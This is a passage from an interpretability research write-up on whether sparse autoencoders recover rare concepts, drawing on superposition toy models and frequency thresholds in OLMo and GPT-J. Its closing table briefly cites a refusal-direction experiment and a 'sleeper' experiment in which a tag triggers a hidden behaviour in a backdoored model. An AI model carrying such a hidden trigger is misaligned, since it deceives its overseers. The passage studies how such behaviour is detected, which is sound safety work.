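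They also used the quality of the linear maps to predict how often a term occurs in the training text. A predictor trained on OLMo came within a factor of ten for 65% of objects in GPT-J's text, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. This method might provide estimated counts for models with unpublished training text, such as Gemma. But the thresholds of the smallest and largest Sonnet autoencoders differ by only slightly more than a factor of ten, so the estimates would be too rough for a lookup.

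### Does a crowded model drop its rare features?

A model could also lack a feature because it has no room for it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* describes a toy model in which the degree of superposition affects whether features are dropped. The model compresses n features into m dimensions, with m much smaller than n, and is trained to recover them. Feature i is present with probability p_i and, when present, has a random size between 0 and 2. The model represents each feature with a vector whose length is close to 1 if the feature is stored and close to 0 if it is dropped.

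The team controlled superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights. With strong weight decay, the model stores the K most frequent features and drops the rest. The loss is then the contribution of the dropped features,

$$L\approx\frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>K}p_i,$$

where 4/3 is the mean squared size of a feature. In the cleanest cases K equals m. This has the same form as the allocation model for autoencoders, except that here the language model does the rationing. A dropped feature has no direction, so no autoencoder could find it.

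Reversing the sign of the weight decay pushes every direction towards a length of 1. When the team did this, the same model with the same number of dimensions stored all the features in overlapping directions, and the cut-off disappeared. The loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because the squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m.

Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps that small, and the most frequent features were the ones that did. The rarer features still had slightly shorter directions and larger overlaps. For GPT-2 small, where m is 768, m²/2 is about 295,000, which is enough for its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but probably not for every person, place and idea in its training text. The rarest features may therefore be harder for an autoencoder to separate even under strong superposition, and the difficulty would increase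 gradually with rarity.

To see which regime real models are in, the team examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the overlaps between rows of each model's final matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 that the toy model predicts for strong superposition. This is reasonable evidence that large models don't drop rare tokens. It is much weaker evidence about rare concepts such as Lewisham, because the model's design gives every token a row but doesn't guarantee every concept a direction.

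Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, asked how fast a toy model learns its features. Without superposition, the strength of feature i at training time t is

$$s_i(t)=a_i\left(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\right),$$

where a_i is the target value, η is the learning rate and λ_i is proportional to the feature's frequency. A feature is half learned when ηλ_i t = ln 2, so a feature that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Every feature therefore needs about the same number of occurrences, much as Merullo and colleagues found for relations.

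When Chen and colleagues used superposition to compress 1,024 features into between 128 and 512 dimensions, the model learned common and rare features in parallel instead of in sequence. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t regardless of the feature frequencies. For one fairly flat frequency distribution, the theory without superposition predicted a decline of only t^−0.09. Chen and colleagues attribute the speed-up to mixing, which evens out how strongly training pushes on each feature.

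These results are hard to reconcile with the thresholds in OLMo and GPT-J if large models are in strong superposition. One possible explanation is that the toy model gives every feature a fixed random direction before training, so it only has to learn how to process the features, using one matrix that they all share. A language model also has to learn the directions, and it has to learn from the text which capital belongs to which country.

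In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues are cautious about the larger claim, listing neural scaling laws among the phenomena that superposition "was proposed to explain". The survey is also relevant to the amortisation gap (the advantage of a slow search over a single encoder pass), which could leave a concept without a latent however common it is in both corpora. In theoretical models, the width a single linear map needs to recover every combination of active features grows almost with the square of the number active at once, while the width needed by a search for the sparsest explanation grows only about linearly.

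### The four cases

A concept can be common or rare in each of the two corpora, which gives four cases. For each case, the table shows whether a dedicated latent should appear if only the autoencoder's training text matters, if only the language model's matters, and if the concept must be common in both.

| Model's text | Autoencoder's text | Only the autoencoder's text matters | Only the model's text matters | Both matter | Closest test |
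|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Latent | Latent | Latent | Sonnet lookup: latent |
| Rare | Rare | None | None | None | Sonnet lookup: none |
| Common | Rare | None | Latent | None | Refusal with the Pile: only a coarse latent |
| Rare | Common | Latent | None | None | Sleeper text with an ordinary model: latents for words |

All three hypotheses make the same predictions where the two corpora are similar, so the Sonnet study doesn't distinguish between them. The refusal experiment counts against the hypothesis that only the language model's training text matters, since the model had a refusal direction but the Pile autoencoder had no clean latent for it. The sleeper experiment counts against the hypothesis that only the autoencoder's training text matters, if a latent for the word "HATE" doesn't count as a latent for the sleeper behaviour.

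Both tests fit their rows only loosely. In the refusal experiment, harmful requests are classed as common because the chat model refuses them, but nobody has counted them in Qwen's training text. In the sleeper experiment, the ordinary model had never seen the link between the tag and the phrase, so the concept was absent rather than rare. No one has tested a concept that the model saw a few hundred times and the autoencoder saw constantly. Counts from OLMo and GPT-J suggest that the model's own features become unreliable in that range.

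OLMo would be a good model for this test because its training text is public. Merullo and colleagues' counting tool searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in about a day on 900 processors. Researchers could choose concepts that occur between ten and a million times in that text, then build training mixtures for the autoencoder in which each concept's frequency is unrelated to its count in OLMo's text. If both corpora matter, the frequency threshold should stay near 1/N for concepts that are common in OLMo's text and rise or disappear for rare ones.
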